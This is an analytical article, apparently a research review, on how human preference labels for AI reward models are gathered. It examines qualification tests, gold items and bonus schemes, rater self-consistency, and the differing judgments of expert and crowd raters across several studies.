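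For the remaining set, raters followed the full protocol, which added search engines and AI assistants. They had to look up factual claims and have an AI model run any code, but they made the final judgment themselves. The scores below are averages across several tests of reward models.

| Training data | Average score | Gain over starting data |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 | |
| With pairs labelled without guidance | 71.4 | 0.4 |
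| With pairs labelled using notes and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With pairs labelled using the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Labelling without guidance already added 0.4 points, so the notes and guidelines account for only 0.7 of the 1.1-point gain. Before the experiment, the researchers trained reward models on each of the three sets to check that the sets were similar, and found differences of up to 0.6 points. The 0.7-point effect is barely larger than that, so it is weak evidence that the guidance helped.

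The full protocol added another 2.1 points, which is harder to explain by differences between the sets. Search and AI tools probably account for much of this gain, but the protocol also contained general principles and specific rules for different kinds of task, and the experiment can't separate their effects from those of the tools. Practice could also have helped if the raters worked through the sets in this order.

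A separate comparison suggests that AI assistance helps mainly with questions that have a right answer. Liu, Zeng and colleagues relabelled pairs that people had already verified and counted how often the new labels matched the old ones. On objective pairs, people without AI tools matched 81% of the time, and a combination of people and AI models matched 87%. On subjective pairs, they matched 76% and 77% of the time, respectively. The comparison somewhat favours AI assistance, because the raters who produced the original labels could also use AI tools.

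The Skywork results therefore extend to reward models, but they are stronger evidence about catching errors than about changing values. About three quarters of the project's pairs were objective, and several of the tests cover mathematics, coding or factual knowledge. A reward model can score higher on those tests whether it favours caution or directness.

The guidelines could still have shifted values without affecting the scores much. An AI model wrote a separate guideline for each pair, so raters who followed it closely may have adopted the model's idea of a good response. The researchers acknowledge that telling raters which qualities to look for makes labels more consistent but may leave out minority preferences. To detect such a shift, they would have needed to compare the reward models on pairs where both responses were accurate and people disagreed about which was better.

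## Do qualification tests and calibration make judgments better or only more alike?

The gold answers in a qualification test can be facts or the developer's opinions, so passing can indicate good judgment or only agreement with the developer. Most tests include both kinds of answers.

### A gate at 80%

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected preferences between pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. The team, from the technology company Tencent and two Chinese universities, hired 16 people with at least a master's degree and used interviews to check that they could read long analytical texts critically in Chinese and English. Each then judged 20 practice pairs whose answers the researchers had agreed on after long discussion. To start live work, a candidate had to match at least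 80% of those answers and then pass a debriefing with the lead rater.

The guidelines list four qualities: whether a report answers the question, and how useful, complete and coherent it is. The researchers gave these no fixed weights because they wanted to capture how people trade them off. But they also told raters to use that order as a tie-breaker when the qualities favored different reports. A rater's own trade-off would show in those cases, so a rater who relies on the tie-breaker records the researchers' trade-off instead.

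Lv and colleagues write that the practice round should align raters' understanding of the four qualities, not enforce "a single 'correct' aesthetic preference". A score out of 20 can't separate misunderstanding from a different preference, because a candidate who understands all four qualities but cares more about completeness than the researchers do will lose marks just as one who skims does. The lead rater might be able to tell the two candidates apart in the debriefing, if he or she is willing to accept a reasonable disagreement.

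The gate does keep out people who guess. It is less good at sorting everyone else, because 20 pairs are few:

| Candidate's long-run rate of matching the researchers | Chance of matching at least 16 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

A candidate who exactly meets the standard fails more than a third of the time, and nearly a quarter of candidates at 70% pass.

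Raters who pass may also agree with each other less often than they agree with the researchers. If two raters each match the researchers 80% of the time and depart from them independently, they agree with each other on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. For a balanced two-way choice, that is a kappa of 0.36. Lv and colleagues review any batch of live work with a kappa below 0.4, so they would have to review a typical batch from these raters. A batch could reach 0.4 because its raters match the researchers more than 80% of the time, or because they depart from the researchers in the same direction. The kappa could be the same in either case, but only the first would make the raters better at extending the researchers' judgment.

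The checks on live work are weaker than the qualification test. About 5% of each batch consists of gold pairs, which the researchers take from the practice set. Raters have already judged and discussed those pairs, so some will remember the answers. A rater who falls below 80% on gold pairs "across a sliding window of 50 items" has to stop and retrain. If the window means 50 items of any kind, it will usually contain two or three gold pairs, and a single miss is enough to fail. If it means 50 gold pairs, a rater needs about 1,000 judgments to fill it, and the average rater made only about 940 (just over 5,000 pairs, with three judgments each, split among 16 raters).

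Lv and colleagues used these labels to train a model that writes a rubric for each research question, rewarding it when an AI judge using the rubric scored the preferred report higher. They then used the rubrics to train research agents. Because there was no comparison group of raters who hadn't passed the gate, the results can't show how the gate affected the agents.

### What research on job ratings found

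Psychologists were studying this problem long before chatbots, because managers who rate employees also disagree. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, reviewed four kinds of training, two of which resemble what AI developers do. **Rater-error training** teaches people to avoid suspicious patterns, such as leniency (high scores for everyone) or halo (letting one strong impression affect every score). **Frame-of-reference training** teaches a shared standard. A trainer defines each quality and describes good and poor examples, trainees rate a practice case, and the trainer then reveals and explains the target score. The practice round at Tencent is close to this, as is the one used by the Polish PLLuM project.

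Error training and accuracy training have different effects. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, then had them rate people on videotape. Accuracy training, which is closely related to frame-of-reference training, made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but did not improve accuracy. People who received both were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* also cites several studies to conclude that error training has "virtually no effect on rating accuracy".

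A plausible reason is that the patterns aren't always errors. Some employees are good at everything, and a rater who has learned to distrust uniform scores may invent a weakness for them. Lv and colleagues similarly warn their preference raters that longer reports, richer formatting and more citations aren't automatically better. That is true, but a rater who overapplies the warning may mark down a long report that deserves to win. The guidelines reduce this risk by giving raters something else to check, such as whether a citation supports the sentence next to it. Even so, they combine warnings with practice on gold answers, which is roughly the combination that did worse than accuracy training alone in Pulakos's experiment.

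Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the 1994 review with more than four times as many studies and again found that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. The gains seemed largest in differential accuracy, which is how well a rater's scores on each quality follow the target scores from one person to the next, and in accuracy about which behaviours occurred. The gain in differential accuracy is encouraging for preference data because a reward model learns from the order in which raters place responses, and a rater who is too harsh on everything can still get that order right.

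In these studies, though, "accuracy" means closeness to a target score, which usually comes from experienced raters who score a tape separately and then agree on a final figure. The Tencent researchers produced their gold labels the same way. So the job-rating studies are good evidence that a short course can bring people closer to a panel's judgment. That is often all an employer needs, since it is entitled to decide what it wants from a sales manager. The same is true of a developer whose raters extend its own judgment. But the studies don't support using such a course when raters are meant to report what the public prefers, because then the panel has no special claim to be right.

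*Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) comes closest to testing whether training makes judgments better or only more alike. It compared the separate components of frame-of-reference training with a carefully designed control group. Teaching raters the content of the standard made them agree more with each other but didn't bring them closer to the target scores. Repeated practice ratings did bring them closer, and feedback helped. So if a developer circulates clearer guidelines and agreement rises, the judgments may not have become more accurate. To find out, the developer would need to test raters against answers it has good reason to trust, on items they haven't practised.

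Discussion among raters may matter less than developers assume. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, randomly assigned 66 people who mark school essays to train in a group or at their own pace with one-to-one conferences. The two methods were equally effective when everyone scored the same 50 essays, though he had expected the groups to do better. Over 99% of scores fell within one point of the experts'. Everyone was trained, so the experiment can't show how much either method helped.

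Training also doesn't always work. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect. The group was small, and surgeons may already share a standard for a good knot. If so, training helps most when raters start with different standards, which is also when a developer should be most careful about whose standard it teaches.

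### What gold items and bonuses reward

Developers can also pay people to match gold answers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that gold items need near-certain answers and should look like ordinary items. If thoughtful people split evenly on an item, developers can't judge a rater's effort from the answer.

A companion paper by several of the same researchers shows how much certainty matters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that a rater judges some share of items carefully and flips a coin on the others. For each item, the chance that the rater and an expert agree is then:

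1/2 + 2 × η × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2)

Here η is the share of items the rater judges carefully, p is the chance that a careful rater prefers response A, and q is the chance that the expert does. The table applies the formula to a rater who is always careful (η = 1). Its last column gives roughly how many checked items a developer would need to distinguish that rater from one who always flips a coin, with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other.

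| Chance that a careful rater, and the expert, prefers A | Careful rater agrees with expert | Coin-flipper agrees with expert | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% | 10 |
| 80% | 68% | 50% | 80 |
| 60% | 52% | 50% | 6,800 |

Developers usually want to catch smaller lapses than constant random guessing, and that takes even more test items. Using three real preference datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that even an ideal test would need about 100 to 500 checked labels per rater to separate fully careful raters from somewhat careless ones. They point out that a company that could afford to have experts check that many labels could hire the experts as raters instead.

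Under this formula, a careful rater with minority tastes can agree with the expert less often than someone who guesses. Suppose the expert prefers the cautious answer 80% of the time and a careful rater prefers the plain one 80% of the time. They will agree on 32% of such items, while a rater who flips a coin without reading the responses will agree with the expert on 50%. A developer who treats agreement as a measure of effort would rank the careful rater below the one who flipped a coin.

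Gold items with certain answers avoid this, but the developer has to find them. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using a reward model to select the pairs it is most confident about, then having experts review them. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the reward model matched more than 90% of the recorded preferences in the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. But a reward model's confidence comes from how consistently earlier raters chose. If those raters followed a guideline to prefer responses with warnings, the model could be as confident that a response with a warning is better as it is that a correct sum is better than a wrong one. New raters would then have to follow the old guideline to be paid in full, and the experts would catch this only if they didn't share the preference for warnings.

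Liu, Cai and colleagues tested gold items on 90 people from the recruitment site Prolific. Each participant judged which response was safer in nine pairs, two of which were gold. Those who got both gold pairs right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For half the participants, the gold pairs looked like the others. The other half saw the same pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response.

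| | Accuracy of people who passed the gold items | Accuracy of people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items that looked ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Gold items with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Accuracy was measured on only the other seven pairs, so even the larger gap is less than one pair per person. With 45 people in each half, the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance. The experiment offered everyone a bonus, so it could test whether gold items identify accurate raters but not whether the bonus makes raters more careful.

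It counted an answer as accurate if the answer matched the dataset's existing label, on pairs where a reward model was also confident. In one pair, about ways to avoid paying for copyrighted material, one response says there are no legal workarounds and the other lists options such as public domain works and fair dealing. The researchers describe such pairs as having relatively clear answers, but someone who knew copyright law might hesitate over this one.

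The theory in the two papers, each with an author at Meta, concerns how raters respond to the pay scheme. If effort were fixed, a good rater's chance of missing the bonus through bad luck would shrink exponentially as the number of gold items grew. But a rater who is nearly sure to pass can save effort until they are only just above the pass mark. The chance of missing the bonus then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items. Going from 100 gold items to 400 cuts it by a factor of about 2.3.

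Liu, Wang and colleagues compare this with pay that rises with every gold item a rater gets right. The cost to the company of being unable to observe effort directly is then inversely proportional to the number of gold items, so using four times as many cuts it to a quarter. They show that no other scheme reduces this cost faster as gold items are added.

Both results assume that raters choose only how hard to work. If the gold answers are the developer's opinions, the bonus also pays raters to predict those opinions and record them as their own. This suits a developer who wants raters to apply its judgment to more cases, but it distorts the data for one who wants to learn what people like, and larger bonuses distort it more.

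### When people disagree with themselves

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a check that needs no gold answers. The developer shows a rater some items twice and counts how often the two choices match. A coin-flipper's choices match half the time, while those of a careful rater with settled preferences nearly always match. The rater's taste doesn't matter, so the dissenter in the earlier example would do well. So would someone who always picks the longer response, because the paper's model of rater behavior includes careful judgment and coin-flipping but not lazy rules.

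The check also depends on careful people giving the same judgment twice, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that they often don't. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves, with only one response in each pair drawing on facts about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of them (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 comparisons (74%) where they had first called one response much better, and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better.

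Some of the other 24 may have ended as "about the same" rather than as reversals. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the difference between "much" and "slightly" might be chance. Still, these people were better placed than any outside expert to know which answer suited them. The researchers had also picked pairs of responses that differed substantially.

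If those ten people were always careful, the model in *How Humans Help LLMs* implies that they were in effect guessing on 64% of the repeats. The researchers expected this share to be reasonably small. At 64%, repeated items would be more informative than expert checks only on pairs that divide people more evenly than 80 to 20.

The retest also bears on the 80% gate. A person who prefers one response in every pair, but picks it only 80% of the time, will repeat a choice on 68% of pairs. Even if the developer's answers match that person's preferences on every pair, they will match only 80% of the answers on average and have a 37% chance of failing a 20-pair gate, as the table above shows. Specialists who spend 15 minutes on two reports may be more consistent than people judging chatbot answers. But a developer who hasn't measured how often its raters repeat their choices can't tell whether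 a failed candidate has different taste, is careless or had an off day.

In response to the retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model only on comparisons where the participant had called one response much better, which left 291 of the 821 judgments that had passed its quality checks. This is a reasonable way to get a clear signal, but it ignores mild preferences, even if most people share them.

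### Does dropping inconsistent raters remove noise or opinions?

Ghafouri and colleagues found more striking cases of people contradicting themselves. One participant in PRISM scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, one rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

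The researchers distinguish several causes. People may have no opinion and answer only because the form requires it, make up a preference on the spot from whatever they notice, misread the task, or have a real opinion that hasn't settled. Of 44 cases where PRISM participants changed their score for identical content by at least 15 points, Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 to having no opinion and 14 to making up a preference on the spot. This sorting is a matter of interpretation, because participants often score several models' responses together, and a greeting might deserve a different score next to different responses.

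Discarding ratings like these loses nothing useful, which supports the view that removing inconsistent raters removes noise. But the more consistent PluriHarms raters were also stricter. The paper's abstract presents the 13.2-point difference as the effect of filtering, but it is the gap between the more and less consistent halves. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

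The figure of 18.6% for prompts on which the majority verdict flipped needs a similar correction. In a simulation described in an appendix, five-rater panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from the whole group on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. These add up to 28 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure probably combines the two. Filtering out inconsistent raters would then flip the verdict on about 11% of prompts, which is still a large effect for a step that a developer might consider routine cleaning.

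It isn't clear that the filter picks out noise, because of how Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency for this analysis. Instead of repeating prompts, they grouped them by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and counted a rater as inconsistent if their scores varied widely within a theme compared with their scores overall. A rater might give a high score to a request for ways to hurt oneself and a low score to a question about which household objects to keep away from a child at risk. That distinction is sensible, but it makes the rater look less consistent than one who scores everything about self-harm at 95. A filter of this kind could favour raters who respond only to the topic over those who judge each request.

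But noise alone could produce the gap in strictness. Random scores on a 100-point scale average around 50. If careful raters consider most of the prompts harmful and score them well above 50, careless raters will look lenient even if they aren't. Existing data could help settle this. If inconsistent raters are merely careless, they should score the mildest prompts higher than other raters do and the worst prompts lower, whereas if they are more permissive, they should give lower scores throughout. Until someone checks, the 13-point gap is compatible with both explanations, so it would be rash to treat the stricter standard as the more accurate one.

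The filter doesn't seem to exclude a recognizable group, since age, politics, education, religion and personality explained almost none of the differences in consistency. People within each group differ in how strict they are, so a developer who checked only that the demographic mix had stayed the same would miss the change.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adding real repeats, at 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that this would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats would be a fairer test than variation within a theme. But the researchers point out that repeats can't reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, since each may give the same answer every time.

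### Do raters follow the procedure?

A qualification test is informative only if raters who pass it keep working the same way, and pay can discourage that. Lv and colleagues ask raters to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair and pay them per pair, at a rate above the local minimum wage for those who read at the expected speed. A rater who takes five minutes per pair earns two to three times as much per hour and still avoids the check on pairs finished in under three minutes. A daily limit of 30 pairs caps how much raters can gain by rushing.

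Pressure to rush can also come from the company, as some of Google's Bard raters complained, though their complaints are disputed. Raters with a grievance have reason to stress this pressure, and the company has reason to play it down. Complaints from a few workers can show that some felt rushed, but not how often rushing changed a label.

Lapses occur even without a quota. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid participants $14 an hour to judge answers to their own questions, and still discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour.

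AI tools make the problem harder to see. OpenAI reportedly dismissed several contractors for using them, but that doesn't show how many other raters do so unnoticed. The usual checks are badly suited to detecting this. The gold items that Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend are those on which a reward model already matches people more than 90% of the time, so a rater who copied a good model's answers would probably reach an 80% pass mark. That rater might also answer repeated items more consistently than an honest one, and two raters who used the same model would agree unusually often.

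The resulting labels could still be wrong about what people want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge given the same personal facts and responses as the participants predicted their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and it favoured the personalized answer substantially more often than they did. Raters who relied on such a judge would push a chatbot towards mentioning personal details that users would rather it left out. Lv and colleagues also use time limits and written reasons, which might catch raters who copy the AI hastily, but a rater can still wait three minutes and have the AI write the reason too.

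## How do expert and crowd raters differ in what they reward?

The word "expert" has different meanings across studies that compare expert and crowd raters. It can mean someone who knows the subject, such as a doctor rating medical answers, or someone trained in the rating task through guidelines, practice and feedback. It can also mean someone close to the developer, such as a researcher who wrote the guidelines.

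A rater who knows the subject can catch errors that the developer would miss. Task training helps a rater apply a standard, regardless of who chose it, while a researcher's labels mainly reflect what the developer wants.

Experts can also influence the labels without doing the rating themselves. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for how chatbots should respond to users with symptoms of psychosis. Non-specialist raters then applied the criteria and reached substantial agreement. The researchers left ratings by specialists to future work, so it isn't clear whether clinicians would have given the same labels.

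### Factual errors

Crowd raters miss factual errors, and they miss more when a response sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models summarize news, describe products and write how-to guides. One group of crowd raters marked specific errors, and another scored overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

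The researchers then used hidden instructions to make some responses more assertive and others less so. To estimate how many errors the crowd had missed, they checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowd raters underreported factual errors, especially in assertive responses. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), though this may be partly because better responses tend to sound more assertive.

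The experts in this comparison were the researchers themselves, who had defined the errors and expected assertiveness to mislead people. They acknowledge that their labels weren't strictly unbiased. The researchers probably differed from the crowd more in care and familiarity with the task than in knowledge of the subjects. Their closeness to the study is less of a problem for judging whether a statement is false than it would be for rating tone, because falsity isn't a matter of taste.

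In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions, which varied in length, factual accuracy and quality of English. They included errors deliberately, so they knew which answers were wrong. The crowd raters were 377 people from Mechanical Turk. The 20 experts each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but no special knowledge of the subjects.

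Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a chess system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. When they asked only about accuracy, the crowd's ratings were 955 for short answers with several major errors and 963 for correct short ones, which means the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. The table gives ratings from a separate question about which answer was better overall, along with the chance of winning under the Elo formula (a tie counts as half a win).

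| Correct short answer compared with | Crowd's ratings | Correct answer wins | Experts' ratings | Correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer with several major errors | 970 and 937 | 55% | 1029 and 832 | 76% |
| Long answer with several major errors | 970 and 1025 | 42% | 1029 and 892 | 69% |

The crowd tended to prefer a long wrong answer to a short correct one, while the experts didn't. The experts judged only 200 pairs, so the estimates from their ratings are rough, but the gaps between the two groups are large.

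Many of the errors didn't take a specialist to spot, such as an answer that recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. The experts may simply have read more carefully, since they took about two minutes per pair, while the crowd could submit a choice after 20 seconds.

The experts favoured long answers more strongly than the crowd did when judging helpfulness. They rated correct long answers at 1208 and correct short ones at 979, while the crowd's ratings were 1045 and 983. But the definition of helpfulness included depth, so the experts were partly following instructions when they preferred longer answers. The crowd's ratings were also closer together on almost everything, because crowd raters were less decisive. In the overall comparisons, Wu and Aji found that experts had the least bias towards length of any group, including the AI judges.

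Both studies used models from 2023, such as Falcon, Llama 2 and the original GPT-4. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, so a rater may now need to know the subject to notice the errors. That would widen the gap between subject experts and other raters, though search engines and AI tools could narrow it.

### When the rule is clear

Crowd raters can come close to an expert when the task is narrow. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. Six crowd raters who had passed a qualification test judged whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively, for example through stereotypes. An independent expert answered the same questions for 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels.

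The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of comments (kappa 0.73), and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert's average kappa with individual crowd raters was 0.65, compared with 0.47 among the crowd raters themselves. The 0.47 comes from a larger set of 1,200 comments, though, so the two figures may reflect different levels of difficulty.

The two specific questions probably account for much of this agreement. In an earlier pilot, raters answered one broad question instead, and their kappa was only 0.175. Because the rating was prescriptive, the agreement doesn't show that the expert and the crowd personally held the same views about hostility. The check also included only one expert, so it can't measure how much experts disagree with each other.

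### Who should judge empathy?

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, a crowd and several language models rate the same 200 conversations for *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. In each conversation, one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The raters answered 21 questions, such as whether the supporter validated the other person's emotions. The agreement figures below are medians across the questions, measured with a form of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement.

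| Comparison | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| Pairs of experts | 0.58 |
| Experts' median rating and a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.60 |
| Experts' median rating and the crowd | 0.33 |

The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but 0.33 matches its question-by-question results. The median of three ratings is steadier, and therefore easier to match, than any one expert's rating, so the model's 0.60 doesn't mean that it outdid the experts.

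Crowd raters gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. When one supporter replied that "we all wish things were different", the experts considered this dismissive. Four crowd raters each interpreted it differently, as validating emotions, encouraging the other person to say more, demonstrating understanding, or dismissing emotions.

But the people who had sought support agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. On six of the nine questions in one dataset, their ratings had a median kappa of 0.33 with the crowd's and 0.11 with the experts'. Kumar and colleagues suggest that support seekers and the crowd may both have inflated their ratings to be nice, which would make them look more alike than they were. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat the experts as simply right. A developer that wants users to feel understood may do better with crowd ratings, while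 one that wants its chatbot to follow what researchers consider good support should use expert ratings.

Kumar and colleagues also conclude that training crowd raters doesn't close the gap with experts. Their evidence is a dataset called EPITOME, whose crowd raters had an hour of training. But by their own figures, the trained crowd fell short of the experts on only one of EPITOME's three questions. The crowd's kappas with the experts' median rating were 0.70, 0.51 and 0.37, while the median kappas between pairs of experts were 0.53, 0.76 and 0.29. In the other three datasets, the crowd's median kappa ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, so the training may have helped a good deal, though EPITOME's different questions and shorter rating scale could explain some of the difference.

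### Doctors who disagree

Experts who know a subject well can still disagree about what makes a good answer. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical responses. In each judgment, a physician decided whether a response met one written criterion. For most responses, two physicians judged each criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

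The physicians said the criterion was met 77% of the time, so they would have agreed by chance on about 65% of cases. Their actual agreement of about 78% therefore corresponds to a kappa a little below 0.4. Borgohain and Mariathas also quote HealthBench's own range of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians, which presumably uses a different calculation. Agreement between physicians and an AI grader fell in the same range.

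Hiring different physicians would probably not reduce disagreement much. Consistent differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench labels, and leaving out the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the disagreement rate. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times higher when a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A developer could therefore avoid some disagreement by giving raters more information, although these factors explained only about 3% of the variation. HealthBench had no crowd raters, so it can't show whether physicians did better than a crowd would have.

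Psychiatrists agreed even less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists a 90-minute calibration session, then had them score 360 AI responses about mental health on eight qualities. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses. The correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses to hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about those on ADHD.

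In interviews afterwards, one psychiatrist prioritized avoiding harm, another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. They also had different standards for whether a chatbot had made its limits clear. The third psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that it was an AI and not a professional, while the first was satisfied if it didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. More practice might have brought their scores together, but only if at least one of them had given up a reasonable standard.

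Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores produces a compromise that matches no clinician's judgment. They may be right, but their figures don't show how often the psychiatrists would have preferred different responses. On the question about limits, the third psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a score of 2. A difference in strictness lowers the intraclass correlation, but it wouldn't matter if each psychiatrist chose the better of two responses. The third psychiatrist's preference for explicit reminders could still change the choice when only one response included a reminder.

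### Judgment that experts can't easily explain

When experts write down their standards for cheaper raters to apply, part of what the experts know may be lost. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of this. Nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry had scored business proposals, and the researchers tried to make a small language model reproduce each expert's scores. Even with the best method for each expert, the model matched only 23% to 46% of the scores exactly.

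One method edited the model using a description of the expert's background. When the researchers added the expert's written criteria, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts. The researchers suggest that expert judgment is partly tacit, so a list of criteria leaves some of it out. But the experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, and may have rationalized their decisions. The editing method also came from work on changing facts in a model, so it may be bad at teaching standards.

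The experts didn't always agree with themselves either. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were the same and the rest had moved by one point. All the reported percentages are multiples of 12.5%, so they could come from as few as eight scores. A one-point change may also not affect how an expert ranks two proposals.

### Taste in prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found that expert and general readers differed enough in taste to reverse which text would be rewarded. Writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and AI models each wrote short passages in the style of well-known authors. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The percentages below show which passage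 they judged better written, and are calculated from the reported odds ratios.

| How the AI imitated the author | Trained writers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| From instructions and examples | 27% | 57% |
| After further training on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

For the AI passages written from instructions, the trained writers agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.41) than the general readers did (0.08). In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), the reasons general readers gave were mostly flow, clarity and ease of reading, while trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and devices such as imagery.

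The trained writers noticed more, but that doesn't make the general readers wrong about what they enjoy. The trained writers had also written the human passages. None of them judged their own work, but they may have favoured a style they had all learned in their programmes.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the general readers' choices between human passages and AI passages written from instructions imply a reward advantage of about 0.3 for the AI style, while the trained writers' choices imply a disadvantage of about 1.0. If a developer mixed labels from both groups, the AI style would lose its advantage once about a quarter of the labels came from trained writers.

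### Facts, taste and values

The case for experts is strongest on checkable facts. A pharmacist may recognize a dangerous dose that would look fine to most people. But the studies of factual errors don't isolate the value of subject knowledge, because their experts were the researchers themselves or people with unrelated degrees. These studies are better evidence for hiring careful raters than for hiring specialists.

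A broad sample of raters is a better guide to taste than a panel of experts if the developer wants to please a broad public. A novelist's opinion of a chatbot's prose is useful if the users are novelists, but it may lead the developer towards prose that most other users like less.

Questions of value often contain questions of fact, so they don't belong entirely to either group. A psychiatrist may know how people tend to react when asked directly about suicide, but that doesn't settle how much of a user's privacy a chatbot should give up to prevent a possible death. Professionals don't have all the relevant facts either. Coyne points out that people in a situation may foresee harms that outsiders miss. Someone who has been suicidal may know that a response would feel like a rejection, even if a clinician considers it safe. A developer looking for such evidence needs people with varied experiences,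 and a sample that matches the population may include too few of them.

Broad samples have weaknesses too. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often answer the value questions that matter most for AI without having a real opinion on them. Experts may have thought longer about such questions, but a panel of three can't represent even its own profession.

The most useful experiment would train one reward model on experts' labels and another on crowd labels for the same pairs of responses, then compare which responses each model scores higher. None of these studies did that, and published examples are hard to find. Existing data would make it possible, because the public MultiPref dataset records raters' expertise along with their preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) used that dataset to study the strength of preferences. Both groups of raters would need the same guidelines and a similar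 number of labels per pair, because differences in either could be mistaken for an effect of expertise. Law and programming also need direct comparisons of experts and crowd raters, since the studies above cover neither field.

### The move towards specialists

Developers are nevertheless hiring more specialists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, which supply programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to companies including OpenAI and Meta. Pay can reach $150 an hour or more. Nvidia also used specialist raters for HelpSteer3.

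*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that reward models often outperform non-expert raters already, so only the best labels can improve them further. This argument works well for mathematics or medicine, where one can check who was right, but less well for tone, because a reward model whose ratings of kindness differ from those of ordinary users hasn't necessarily outperformed them.

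Specialists also bring their own tastes to the work. Suppose a developer hires accountants for their knowledge of tax and asks them to compare two correct answers to a tax question, one of which also advises the user to see an accountant. The accountants might prefer the more cautious answer because they have seen people get into trouble without advice, or because their profession writes that way. If the developer records only their overall preference, the reward model could learn to favour advice to consult a professional on other subjects too.

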